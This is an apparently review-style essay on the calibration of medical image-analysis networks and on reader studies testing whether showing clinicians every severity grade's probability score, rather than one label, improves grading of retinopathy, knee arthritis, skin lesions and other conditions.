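Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested how changes in the mix of cases affect calibration on 30 medical image tasks, including retinal photographs and X-rays. They trained each network, then varied the mix in the test data until the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as the mix moved away from the development data. Temperature scaling was not enough to correct this, because it treats every class the same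 way, and a change in disease rates requires a different correction for each class. Their method divides the raw outputs by a temperature and also adds a separate number for each class, fitted with weights that reflect the new rates. It kept the calibration error close to zero, even when their estimates of the rates were slightly off.

Fixed thresholds like those in Krause and colleagues' retinal network have the same weakness. Godau and colleagues found that cut-offs tuned on development data did not carry over to data with different disease rates. Of the 53 papers they reviewed that used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

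Developers can themselves create the mismatch between grade rates in training and in the clinic. Tiulpin and colleagues balanced their training data by repeating images from the rarer grades, which leads a network to overestimate how likely those grades are in a clinic. Adjusting the scores requires only an estimate of the clinic's rates, for example from medical records. According to *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), software can estimate these rates reliably from the clinic's own data, without new expert grades.

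Adjusting for how common each grade is does not help when the images themselves look different. Alam and colleagues tested their knee network on two groups of patients in Bangladesh. "Doubtful" was the most common grade in both groups, whereas "none" was the most common in the original dataset. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the experts was 0.86 on the original dataset and 0.80 on images from a single hospital, which had similar image noise. It fell to 0.66 on images from a multi-centre teleradiology service, where image quality varied much more. These figures measure agreement, not calibration, but a network that misreads unfamiliar images is unlikely to give trustworthy scores for them.

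*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that methods that improve calibration on images unlike the training data often worsen it on images similar to that data. In the same experiments, networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

A network can still be well calibrated outside the original clinic. In *Dino2-DR*, Cascone, Di Biasi and colleagues (2025) trained a retinopathy grader on two collections of photographs and tested it on six others. It was right only 66% of the time, but its calibration error stayed below 0.05 on every collection, with an optional temperature-scaling step. A clinician might reasonably prefer such a network to one that is right 75% of the time but always gives near-certain scores. Few published comparisons would help a clinic choose. Poyrazer,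 Yagci and Erten (2026) observe in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* that most report how well the networks tell grades apart and neglect calibration.

### Three reasons for a split score

A well-calibrated network might score a retinal photograph 0.45 for mild and 0.45 for moderate. The clinician still wouldn't know why the score is split, and the reason affects what to do next.

The retina may lie on the border between mild and moderate. For example, its only suspicious lesion might be a red spot close to the size at which a microaneurysm counts as a haemorrhage. Looking longer will not settle the grade, because the scale has nothing in between, so the clinician can only ask whether grading too low or too high would do more harm.

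Experts may also disagree about the label. If half the graders who labelled the training images called such spots haemorrhages and half called them microaneurysms, the network learns to split its score between the two grades. The scores then predict which label a grader would choose, which is not quite the same as predicting the state of the retina. A second reader or a sharper photograph may settle which label is correct.

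If a photograph is unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a new camera gives healthy vessels an odd colour, the scores mean very little and the clinician should set them aside.

The five scores can show that the network is uncertain, and between which grades. A split between neighbouring grades is a reasonable sign of a borderline case or a disputed label, but the scores can't distinguish the two, which often occur together. The scores are a poor guide for unfamiliar images, because the softmax formula allows an unusual photograph to score 0.95 for "none".

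Telling the three apart requires information besides the scores. For border cases, a network can estimate severity as a single number on a continuous scale and turn it into a grade by counting how many cut-offs the number passes. *AGE-Net* (2026) does this for knees and is trained to report more uncertainty close to a cut-off. If the cut-offs were 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, a knee at 1.45 would get grade 1, and a clinician who saw the number would know that the knee was almost grade 2. For disputed labels, the developer can have several experts grade the same images and record how their grades differ.

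Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, detect unfamiliar images by adding a component that reconstructs the input from the features the network extracted. A poor reconstruction suggests that the case is unlike the training data. They tested this on images by mixing in other kinds, such as chest X-rays among retinal scans. Their measure identified the unfamiliar images better than disagreement among several networks did.

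Wang and colleagues' measure was not always better at flagging ordinary mistakes than entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are spread. In lung cancer records, their measure's correlation with the size of the network's error was 0.69, compared with 0.68 for entropy. In colorectal cancer records, the correlations were 0.60 for their measure and 0.70 for entropy. A retinal grader could sensibly show both the grade scores, to indicate doubt between grades, and a separate warning for an unfamiliar photograph.

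### When the reference standard is in dispute

Calibration compares scores with the reference standard, so anyone who disputes the standard can also dispute the scores. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much can depend on the standard. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to decide whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with an AI's help, at least four weeks apart and in random order. The images came from a public archive that labelled 25 knees as healthy and 25 as arthritic, with none in the doubtful grade. By design, the AI agreed with those labels on 35 of the 50 images.

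Measured against the archive's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% alone to 65.3% with the AI, a statistically significant gain. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two radiology trainees grade the same X-rays without seeing the labels. After discussion, this panel placed 23 of the 50 X-rays in the doubtful grade and moved five of the 25 "healthy" knees to early arthritis or worse.

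On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. This rise was not significant in the main analysis, though a secondary test did show a small gain. Accuracy was higher in both conditions partly because 21 of the 27 knees were arthritic, so always answering "arthritis" would have scored 77.8%.

Part of the drop came from leaving out the doubtful images rather than from correcting labels. By the archive's labels, seeing the AI's output raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on the 23 doubtful knees, where the panel thought there was no clear answer, and by 2.5 points on the clear ones. The AI had itself learned from labels in the same archive. Baltay and colleagues also kept all 50 images and counted every doubtful knee first as healthy, then as arthritic. The gain was not significant either way.

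The panel's grades can also be wrong. Before discussion, its three members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five-grade scale, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). They also graded more severely on average than the archive, which may explain many of the changes. We can safely conclude only that the measured benefit depends on which experts define the right answer. Measures of reliance depend on this too. Students followed a wrong output in 15.6% of AI-assisted readings by the archive's labels and in 7.8% on the panel's clear images.

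The experiment provides little evidence of how clinicians would use grade scores, since its readers were teenagers without medical training who saw a yes-or-no answer. But it does illustrate a gap in yes-or-no displays. Baltay and colleagues left doubtful knees out of the AI's training, so it could not report "doubtful" as a finding. A five-grade network can give that grade a score of 0.90, which represents fairly high confidence that the signs are equivocal, not a split between "none" and "early".

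The "confidence" on the students' screens measured how far the AI's score was from an even split, not the chance that the AI was right. If p is the AI's score for arthritis, the screen showed |2p − 1| as a percentage. A score of 0.75 appeared as 50%, and one of 0.55 as 10%. A student could easily have read 10% as "almost certainly wrong", when the AI had scored its answer as slightly more likely right than wrong. Baltay and colleagues did not test how the students understood the percentage.

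### Confidence that a language model states

Language models that can read images raise a similar problem. When a user asks one how sure it is, the model writes a number as part of its answer, but that number need not come from a calculation over the possible grades. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested such stated confidence on three sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They used two small open models, so the figures may not carry over to the largest current systems.

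MedGemma answered 47% of the questions correctly on average, with an average calibration error of 0.416. Senoglu and colleagues then trained it so that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. They included versions of each question with the image blacked out, so that it would give lower confidence when the visual evidence was missing. The calibration error fell to 0.155, and accuracy did not fall.

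Better calibration did not always help to identify wrong answers. On the hardest questions, training cut the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.184, but a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 51% of the time, about chance level. On an easier set, a method that only changed the prompts had a lower calibration error than the trained model, 0.050 against 0.184. It did so by keeping its confidence close to the average accuracy, and it ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 69% of the time, compared with 93% for the trained model. The trained model would be more useful to a clinician deciding which answers to check, despite its larger calibration error.

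Even a reliable stated confidence covers only the answer the model chose. Like a top label shown with its score, it doesn't show how likely each of the other grades is.

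## Whether showing scores makes severity grading more accurate

Imperfectly calibrated scores can still help a doctor. If a network scores an eye 0.35 for "moderate" when the true chance is 0.20, seeing that bar on the chart can still prompt the doctor to check the photograph again for a haemorrhage. Sayres and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether seeing all five grade scores makes doctors' grades more accurate.

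### Ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs

The readers were five general ophthalmologists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow who had recently finished training. They graded 1,796 photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes under three conditions: without assistance, with a bar chart of the network's five grade scores, and with the chart plus a heatmap of the parts of the retina that most influenced the scores. About 70% of the eyes had no retinopathy, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms*. The article reports a talk with Ehsan Rahimy, one of the researchers and a consultant to Google.

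*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract of the experiment, lists nine readers and 1,804 photographs. It also reports that each doctor saw each photograph under only one condition, so nobody could remember an eye from an earlier reading. In many other reader studies, people read the images first alone and then with help some weeks later, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

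The table gives the results for moderate disease or worse. Sensitivity is the share of eyes with such disease that the doctors caught, and specificity is the share of the other eyes that they cleared. The last two rows apply those rates to a hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have moderate disease or worse.

| | Alone | Chart of scores | Chart and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
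| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Patients missed | 206 | 125 | 113 |
| Needless referrals | 306 | 351 | 405 |

With the chart, the clinic would miss 81 fewer patients and make 45 more needless referrals, which is worthwhile if a missed referral is anywhere near ten times as bad as a needless one. Adding the heatmap would catch another 12 patients but lead to 54 more needless referrals, which is worthwhile only if a missed referral is more than 4.5 times as bad. The difference in sensitivity between the two displays is small enough to be due to chance.

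The chart also helped doctors choose the exact grade (P < 0.001), and nearly all the improvement was in diseased eyes. In the earlier abstract, doctors chose the exact grade for 47.5% of diseased eyes when working alone, 56.9% with the chart, and 61.5% with the chart and heatmap. Seven in ten eyes were healthy, so the chart's gain of 9.4 percentage points on diseased eyes adds only about 3 points to accuracy over all the photographs.

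The doctors also seem to have become more alike. The 95% confidence interval for their average sensitivity was 72.3% to 86.5% when they worked alone and 85.1% to 89.9% with the chart. The second interval is about a third as wide, which suggests that the weaker readers caught up with the stronger ones. That is good for patients, who can't choose who reads their photograph, but the interval would also narrow if all the doctors relied on the same network.

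### Copying the tallest bar

Modern Retina reports that the general ophthalmologists were less accurate than the network when working alone and matched it with either kind of help. The retina specialists matched the network alone and surpassed it with help.

The generalists could have achieved their results by copying the tallest bar on every chart and ignoring the shorter ones, which would have made them exactly as accurate as the network's top label. The figures for diseased eyes in the earlier abstract also fit this explanation, since the network gave the exact grade for 57.5% of them and the doctors with the chart averaged 56.9%. But doctors would also have the same average if they corrected some of the network's errors and rejected as many of its right answers.

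The specialists did better than the network, so they must have rejected some of its wrong grades rather than copying them all. But they could have done that without seeing the lower scores. Suppose a specialist and a network each grade 80 of 100 eyes correctly. Both are right on 68, only the specialist is right on 12, only the network is right on another 12, and both are wrong on 8. If the specialist sees only the network's top grade, rechecks the 24 eyes that only one of them graded correctly, and settles on the right grade for 16, the total rises to 84. That is better than either did alone, because the specialist rechecked the eyes where they disagreed.

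The result for specialists also depends on very few people. The published paper attributes it to the four retina specialists, while Taly and colleagues attribute it to fellows and trainees.

### Heatmaps, time and confidence

For most photographs, adding the heatmap to the chart brought no further benefit. The heatmap improved accuracy on eyes with retinopathy but reduced it on eyes without (P = 0.006). One plausible reason is that a heatmap colours part of every photograph, even a healthy one, which makes it easier to mistake a speck of dust for a lesion. According to the earlier abstract, the heatmap did help beyond the chart for diseased eyes about which the network was unsure, photographs of poor quality, and proliferative disease with signs that readers often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

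*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, which describes a more recent screening tool, cites earlier work on heatmaps as a reason to show them only when the network reports disease. Healthy eyes that the network clears therefore get no heatmap, but a healthy eye that it wrongly flags still gets one, where a convincing highlight could do the most harm.

Doctors took longer with the chart than alone, and longest with the chart and heatmap. They did not know beforehand that anyone was timing them. They read faster under all three conditions as the experiment went on, most sharply with heatmaps, so part of the extra time was probably due to unfamiliarity. Their confidence was lowest when they read alone, higher with the chart, and highest with the chart and heatmap, which made them less accurate on healthy eyes.

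### Two eyes from the experiment

Google published two examples. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes the first, a photograph in which the specialists who set the reference standard found proliferative disease. Two of the three doctors who graded it without the scores missed the disease. The network gave proliferative disease its highest score, and all three doctors who saw the scores caught it. Showing only the top label would presumably have been enough here.

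The second eye gives stronger support for showing every grade's score. The reference grade was moderate, but the network scored "none" highest and gave "moderate" a lower score. Two of the three doctors who worked alone called the eye healthy, which in a clinic could have meant the patient wasn't referred. All three who saw the scores graded it moderate. Sayres and Krause suggest that seeing some evidence for moderate disease, even when another grade scores higher, may prompt doctors to examine the photograph more carefully.

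Image A is such a case, with scores of 0.50 for "none" and 0.35 for "moderate". A display with only the top label would have indicated a healthy eye, which two of three unaided doctors already believed. The second bar could plausibly have led them to the right grade, which the top label alone probably could not have done.

But this is one eye, which Google chose to illustrate the point, and different doctors graded it with and without the scores. Suppose two of the six would have called the eye healthy either way. The chance that both were among the three working without the scores is one in five. Across 1,796 photographs, many would show this pattern by luck.

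Software could also apply thresholds like Krause and colleagues' to the same scores. With a low enough threshold for "moderate", it could label this eye "moderate", and the doctor would benefit from the second-highest score without seeing it. But it would also give that label to other eyes with a similar score and no disease.

### The comparison that nobody has made

No group in the experiment saw the top label alone. The gain in sensitivity of 8.1 percentage points therefore combines two effects that the design can't separate:

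$$\underbrace{\text{chart} - \text{alone}}_{8.1} = (\text{label} - \text{alone}) + (\text{chart} - \text{label})$$

The argument for showing every score concerns only the last term. That term could account for most of the 8.1 points, or it could be zero, or negative if the extra bars led doctors to reject correct labels. On a different set of images, Krause and colleagues' network, with its thresholds, detected 97.1% of moderate or worse disease and correctly classified 92.3% of the other eyes as below that level. Doctors who accepted labels that sensitive might have detected more disease than the 87.5% that doctors detected with the chart, but with more false alarms.

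No published trial appears to have compared showing clinicians only the top grade with showing them a score for every grade on an ordered severity scale. Researchers have compared several displays for skin lesions, but those diagnoses have no severity order. Djoumessi and colleagues showed ophthalmologists the predicted class and its confidence, but the ophthalmologists decided only whether an eye had any retinopathy. With two classes, a confidence of 0.70 in one means 0.30 in the other, so this display already gave both scores.

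The closest trial tested pharmacists checking pills. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, researchers randomly assigned licensed American pharmacists to software that either did or did not show how certain it was. Each pharmacist checked 100 mock prescriptions with the software and 100 without it, in random order. A retinal trial could copy this design, but the pharmacists saw a different kind of information from a score for every grade. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes a similar display. The model made 50 predictions for each pill, and a histogram showed the spread of the 50 probabilities for the drug it had named. A wide spread would warn the pharmacist that the software was unsure, but the histogram gave no scores for other drugs. The pharmacists could also only accept or reject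 each prescription.

Research in other fields has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for disease in the oesophagus but did not test the effect of showing them probabilities. It recommends testing whether showing the model's confidence changes decisions.

A trial to settle the question for retinal grading would not have to be much larger than the one by Sayres and colleagues. It would have to analyse separately the photographs where the top label is wrong and the true grade has the second-highest score, because the lower scores matter most there. Suppose that 3% of 1,796 photographs, or about 54, are of this kind. Ten doctors spread over three conditions would produce roughly 180 readings of them per condition. If half the readings were correct with the label alone, the trial would need about 170 independent readings per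 condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would actually need more, because readings of the same photograph are not independent. Averages over all the photographs would hide even a large effect, since a rise of 15 percentage points on 3% of them raises overall accuracy by less than half a point.

### How much a label can do without scores

Studies with simpler displays show how much accuracy can rise when clinicians see no scores. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026), 13 ear specialists and residents diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum, first alone and then, three months later, with a network's answer. The main diagnosis was chronic infection with a hole in the eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The network calculated probabilities, but the screen showed only the resulting category. It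 also reported four other findings, such as a ventilation tube, which can accompany the main diagnosis and were not alternatives to it.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the network's answer | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 48 |

All three groups improved by more than the 8.1 points in the retinal experiment, though they saw only the network's label. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison. The ear study tested diagnosis rather than severity grading, its network was right on 95% of the images, and Yi and colleagues had excluded every image on which their two annotators disagreed. Everyone also saw the images without the label first, so some of the gain may be due to practice. Even so, such a large improvement without scores makes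 it unsafe to credit the lower scores with the gain that Sayres and colleagues found.

The last column of the table counts cases where the clinician first disagreed with the network and still disagreed after seeing its answer. Clinicians were correct in only 33 of these 104 overrides, but in 379 of the 395 cases where they switched to the network's answer. They therefore had trouble telling which labels to reject, and junior residents had the most trouble. Scores might have helped them by showing which labels the network had barely preferred, but Yi and colleagues note that they did not test whether information about confidence would change clinicians' decisions. Seeing the label alone did not add to the median time per image, which was 3 seconds with or without it.

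Software for knee arthritis shows one proposed grade in a similar way. In *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment* (Smolle, Goetz and colleagues, 2022), three orthopaedic surgeons graded the same knee X-rays first without the software and then, at least two weeks later, with a report from it. The report gave measurements of the joint, a proposed grade on the five-grade Kellgren–Lawrence scale, and proposed grades for three signs of arthritis. The software also computes a confidence score for its recommendation. Smolle and colleagues used that score to plot the software's performance but do not describe showing it to the surgeons.

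Agreement among the surgeons on the overall grade doubled, from 0.39 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their accuracy in deciding whether a knee had arthritis (grade 2 or above) rose from 76% to 82%. They correctly cleared 88% of the knees without arthritis, up from 65%, but caught only 78% of those with it, down from 83%. (The paper's text has a rise instead of this fall, but the accuracy figures match its table, which shows the fall.) With 73 arthritic knees and 42 others, this comes to about ten fewer false alarms and four more missed cases per surgeon.

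The doubling in agreement could mean that the three surgeons learned to apply the scale properly, or that they all anchored on the same proposed grades. Smolle and colleagues doubt that anchoring played a large part, because the surgeons did better with the report than the software did alone. That rules out copying, but a surgeon can move halfway towards a proposed grade and still correct the software's worst errors. The archive's own readers set the reference grades, and other experts might dispute them, as Baltay and colleagues' panel disputed the grades for another set of knees.

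Agreement between readers can also rise more reliably than accuracy. When radiologists at three European centres graded knees with commercial software, agreement increased across all the readers, but only three of the six junior radiologists performed better, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves evaluations of knee osteoarthritis on x-rays*. In RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, a commentator on that study proposes addressing automation bias through governance and training, neither of which would require a different display.

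### Marks that leave the grade to the reader

A display can also show where the disease is and leave the clinician to judge its severity. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on early tooth decay. Six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists staged 369 tooth surfaces, from sound to deep decay, on 25 X-rays. At least four weeks later, they staged the surfaces again with software that marked suspected lesions without showing a stage or score.

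Only the students staged the teeth more accurately with the marks. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and larger errors count for more, their score rose from 0.59 to 0.66, close to the software's 0.67. The dentists stayed at 0.71, and the radiologists went from 0.75 to 0.73, a change that could be due to chance.

The dentists and radiologists also appear to have missed more decay when the software's marks were on the screen. The share of lesions they found fell from 72% to 64% for dentists and from 78% to 70% for radiologists. With 152 decayed surfaces in the set, that is about 12 more missed lesions per reader. The software marked almost no sound surfaces, but it found only 55% of the lesions. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues think readers anchored on the marks and looked less closely at unmarked surfaces.

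When the software leaves a surface unmarked, the reader can't tell whether it scored the surface as certainly sound or just below the threshold for a mark. A retinal display loses the same information when it shows "none" for both image A and image B. A score for every stage would separate the two kinds of surface, but it would also put four numbers on each of 369 surfaces. That is a lot to read for a dozen lesions, and it might well take up the average of 12.3 minutes per session that the marks saved.

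### When confidence rises more than accuracy

With the marks on the screen, all three groups in the caries study became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed among students and dentists, so their doubt became a poorer guide to which surfaces to check again. The gap remained clearer among the radiologists.

Breast imaging gives the clearest example of confidence rising more than agreement with experts. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents assess 223 breasts on a standard scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious of cancer). Four weeks later, the residents reviewed their answers with software that marked suspicious regions and gave one of four levels: no findings, or low, medium or high suspicion.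 Exact agreement with two expert radiologists rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Residents rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 70.0% of readings without the software and 81.3% with it.

In 325 of the 2,230 readings, residents changed their confidence but kept their category. They said they made this change because they trusted the software over their initial judgement in 271 of these readings, and because they had overlooked a finding in only 18. When they changed the category, they moved closer to the experts 131 times and further away 80 times.

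However, exact agreement understates how much the software helped these residents. Doctors consider a biopsy from category 4 upwards, so that boundary matters more than the others on the breast scale, much like the boundary between mild and moderate retinopathy. Of the breasts that the experts placed in category 4 or 5, the residents placed 72.0% in those categories without the software and 82.3% with it. They kept about 94% of the other breasts below category 4 in both cases. A single suspicion level can therefore help at the boundary that matters most. But the experts' categories are not biopsy results, so this doesn't show that the residents found more cancers.

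Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reviewed its answers without the software, so some of the added confidence may have come from simply looking at the image again and seeing one's own earlier answer.

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* found a similar pattern with lung scans and also varied what the software showed. After seeing the software's findings, radiologists changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments. Their confidence in those nodules changed in 82 assessments, rising in 75 of them. The type of output made no significant difference to their assessments, although a modest difference would be hard to detect with 140 assessments.

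Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues conclude that software should communicate its uncertainty, for example with a map of its confidence at each point in the image, and should suggest a stage as well as a location. A chart of grade scores communicates uncertainty between grades, yet the ophthalmologists who saw one became more confident on average. This is welcome if the increase came mostly from eyes they graded correctly. It would be more informative to measure their confidence on eyes where the two highest scores are nearly equal, because a doctor who notices the second score should be less sure of the grade on those eyes than one who sees only the label.

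## Whether clinicians use the lower scores and weigh them well

A doctor can ignore the second-highest score on a chart or give it far too much weight. Sayres and colleagues' ophthalmologists graded more accurately on average with a chart of five scores, but that average doesn't show which scores they used. The best evidence on how people use the lower scores comes from experiments with skin lesions, and the best evidence on how well they weigh a network's probabilities comes from radiologists reading chest X-rays.

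### Four kinds of help with skin lesions

Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler turned skin cancer diagnosis into an online game to attract as many experts as possible, as they describe in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*. For the resulting experiment, published in 2020, they had 302 people from 41 countries diagnose magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, a quarter were training in dermatology, and most of the others were general practitioners.

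Each lesion belonged to one of seven classes, of which three were cancerous or precancerous, including melanoma, and four were benign, including ordinary moles. The raters diagnosed each photograph first without support, then again with one of four kinds of support.

| Support | What the rater saw | More accurate than alone? | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for every class | The network's seven probabilities | Yes | 4.6 s |
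| Malignancy score | One probability that the lesion was cancerous or precancerous | No | 5.2 s |
| Similar images | The four closest known cases from each class | No | 16.5 s |
| Crowd's answers | How often earlier human raters had chosen each class | Yes | 4.5 s |

When clinicians saw the network's score for every class, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing the same network's malignancy score did not improve their accuracy, and neither did seeing similar images.

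Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the form of support matters, and they explain that it should match the task. The raters had to name one of seven diagnoses. A malignancy score of 84% could help someone decide whether to take a biopsy, but it leaves three diagnoses to choose from. Raters shown similar images had to work out the diagnosis from them, which took more than three times as long, and they opened fewer of the images as the game went on.

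For retinopathy, this reasoning favours showing the combined score for moderate disease or worse, the counterpart of the malignancy score, when clinicians decide whether to refer, and the five separate scores when they choose an exact grade. But the skin classes have no order of severity, so the experiment couldn't test how people handle scores that cluster around neighbouring grades.

No group saw only the name of the top class, so some or all of the gain could have come from that label. Each batch of 28 photographs contained four from every class, so the network's top class would be right about 77.7% of the time, its average success rate across the classes. A rater who always chose the network's top class would have done about as well as the average rater did with all seven scores.

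The same pattern appears with a newer network. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports that 41 clinicians diagnosed the same seven classes with 69% accuracy unaided and 80% when they saw the network's score for every class. The network alone reached 81%. The paper attributes this near tie to clinicians accepting the network's advice selectively, but they should have beaten the network if they had mostly rejected its mistakes.

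In the 2020 experiment, researchers simulated groups of three to five raters. For each class, they averaged the share of the group that chose it with the network's score for it. The class with the highest average was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the groups alone. The seven scores therefore held information that could improve on the network's top label, at least when a computer combined them with several people's opinions.

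### Which answers the raters changed

When raters changed their diagnosis, they almost always switched to the network's top class. Some raters kept a diagnosis that disagreed with the top class, but usually only if the network ranked their diagnosis second or third. Raters also switched more often when the top class scored far above their initial diagnosis.

This limits one benefit of using Bayes' rule, which is that the best combined answer can be a grade that neither the clinician nor the network chose. When the clinician read image B as "moderate" and the network's top label was "none", the best combined answer was "mild", which had the network's second-highest score. The skin raters rarely switched to an answer like this. Clinicians might do so more readily on a severity scale, where "mild" is a natural compromise between "none" and "moderate", but they could then be choosing the middle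 grade without weighing the scores.

Raters responded sensibly to low malignancy scores. When they switched a diagnosis between benign and malignant, their average cut-off was a malignancy score below 25%, although nobody had told them to use a low cut-off or how accurate the network was. Later in the work, the researchers adopted the raters' implied cut-off of 17%. By the referral threshold formula, 1/(1 + r), that suits someone who considers a missed cancer about five times as bad as a false alarm.

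In one experiment, 12 dermatologists became better at detecting melanoma with a network's help, without many more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* suggests a similar explanation, that dermatologists may change their minds more readily towards a malignant diagnosis.

Experience and confidence also affected how often raters changed their diagnoses. The least experienced raters changed 26.0% of theirs and the experts 14.7%. The researchers counted an answer as confident if the rater gave it faster than that rater's average.

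| | Confident experts | Unconfident experts |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the top class disagreed with them | 29.8% | 53.9% |
| Net gain in accuracy from the scores | −0.7% | 13.4% |

The small loss among confident experts could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the network or not use it, since they are usually right. That is a reasonable way to save time, but speed is a rough measure of confidence, and an expert who is quick and wrong would lose the only warning on the screen. The least experienced raters tended to accept contradictory advice even when they were confident.

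In a smaller test, eight dermatologists and three trainees reconsidered suspicious lesions from their own clinics, without knowing that they had already treated the patients. When shown the network's seven scores, they changed "remove" to "monitor" in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no increase in harmful changes for malignant ones. Their diagnostic accuracy rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. No comparison group reconsidered the cases without the scores, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

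### Does a second-place score inform an override or license it?

A rater who keeps a diagnosis that the network ranked second may have weighed its score against the top one, or may have already decided and used that score to justify not changing. The finding about second- and third-ranked diagnoses fits both explanations.

When clinicians keep their own diagnosis over the network's top answer, that diagnosis would often rank second or third in the network's scores even if the screen hid every score except the top one. A dermatologist who sees a dark, uneven spot will probably think of a melanoma or a mole, and a network trained on dermatologists' cases will probably rank those two highly as well.

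The effect of the gap between scores is better evidence that the numbers influenced people, but the top score alone could explain much of that effect, since a gap above 0.50 requires a top score above 0.50. Showing only "melanoma, 0.90" might persuade as many people to switch as the full chart does.

The gap is also the wrong quantity to use, because Bayes' rule depends on the ratio of the two scores. Suppose the rater's examination is five times as likely to produce their diagnosis if that diagnosis is right as if the top class is right. On one lesion, the top class scores 0.60 and the rater's diagnosis 0.30. On another, the scores are 0.32 and 0.02. The gap is 0.30 both times, but Bayes' rule favours the rater's diagnosis by 2.5 to 1 on the first lesion and the top class by about 3 to 1 on the second. A rater who used the scores well would keep their diagnosis on the first lesion and switch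 to the top class on the second.

Rank is an even poorer guide on a short severity scale. A clinician reads both retinal images as "moderate", a grade that ranks second in the network's scores for image A and third for image B. If the clinician overrides the network whenever their own grade is in its top three, they will record "moderate" for both. But combining the clinician's reading with the scores gives "moderate" a 0.78 chance in image A and only 0.13 in image B.

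A trial comparing the full chart with the top label alone could also separate the two accounts. If the lower scores help clinicians judge which answer is right, clinicians shown the chart should keep more of their own right answers and fewer of their wrong ones. If the scores only make clinicians feel justified in sticking with their own answers, they should keep more of both.

### Less confident scores

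Three years later, many of the same researchers tested two sets of scores for the same seven classes in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023). One set came from an ordinary network. The other came from a second model, trained with rewards and penalties that dermatologists had set. Missing a melanoma carried a larger penalty than most other mistakes.

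The second model's scores were much more evenly spread. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero when one class has the whole score and 2.81 bits when seven classes share it equally. The typical value rose from 0.30 bits, about the entropy of scores of 0.95 and 0.05, to 1.46 bits, about that of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Entropy also rose on images that the models got wrong, so the second model's scores showed more uncertainty when it made mistakes.

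Working alone, 89 dermatologists diagnosed 68.0% of lesions correctly. They diagnosed 75.3% correctly with the ordinary network's scores and 79.9% with the second model's. The models were almost equally accurate, averaging 77.8% and 79.2% across the classes. Barata and colleagues suggest that the dermatologists did better with the second model because it was less overconfident. If so, they considered the size of the scores as well as the label.

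But the labels had changed too. The ordinary network caught 61.4% of melanomas and the second model caught 79.5%, mainly because the second model mistook fewer of them for moles. The dermatologists' accuracy on melanoma also rose, from 69.4% with the ordinary network's scores to 83.9% with the second model's. To isolate the effect of less confident scores, a developer could apply a higher temperature to the same network.

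### Deliberately wrong scores

Another arm of the 2020 experiment, with 155 raters, tested the effect of wrong scores. Where the network's top class was correct, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest one. Compared with working alone, raters' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the true scores and fell by a median of 6.3% with the altered ones. Tschandl and colleagues found that both novices and experts were susceptible, and attributed the harm to the same trust that raters need to benefit from the network.

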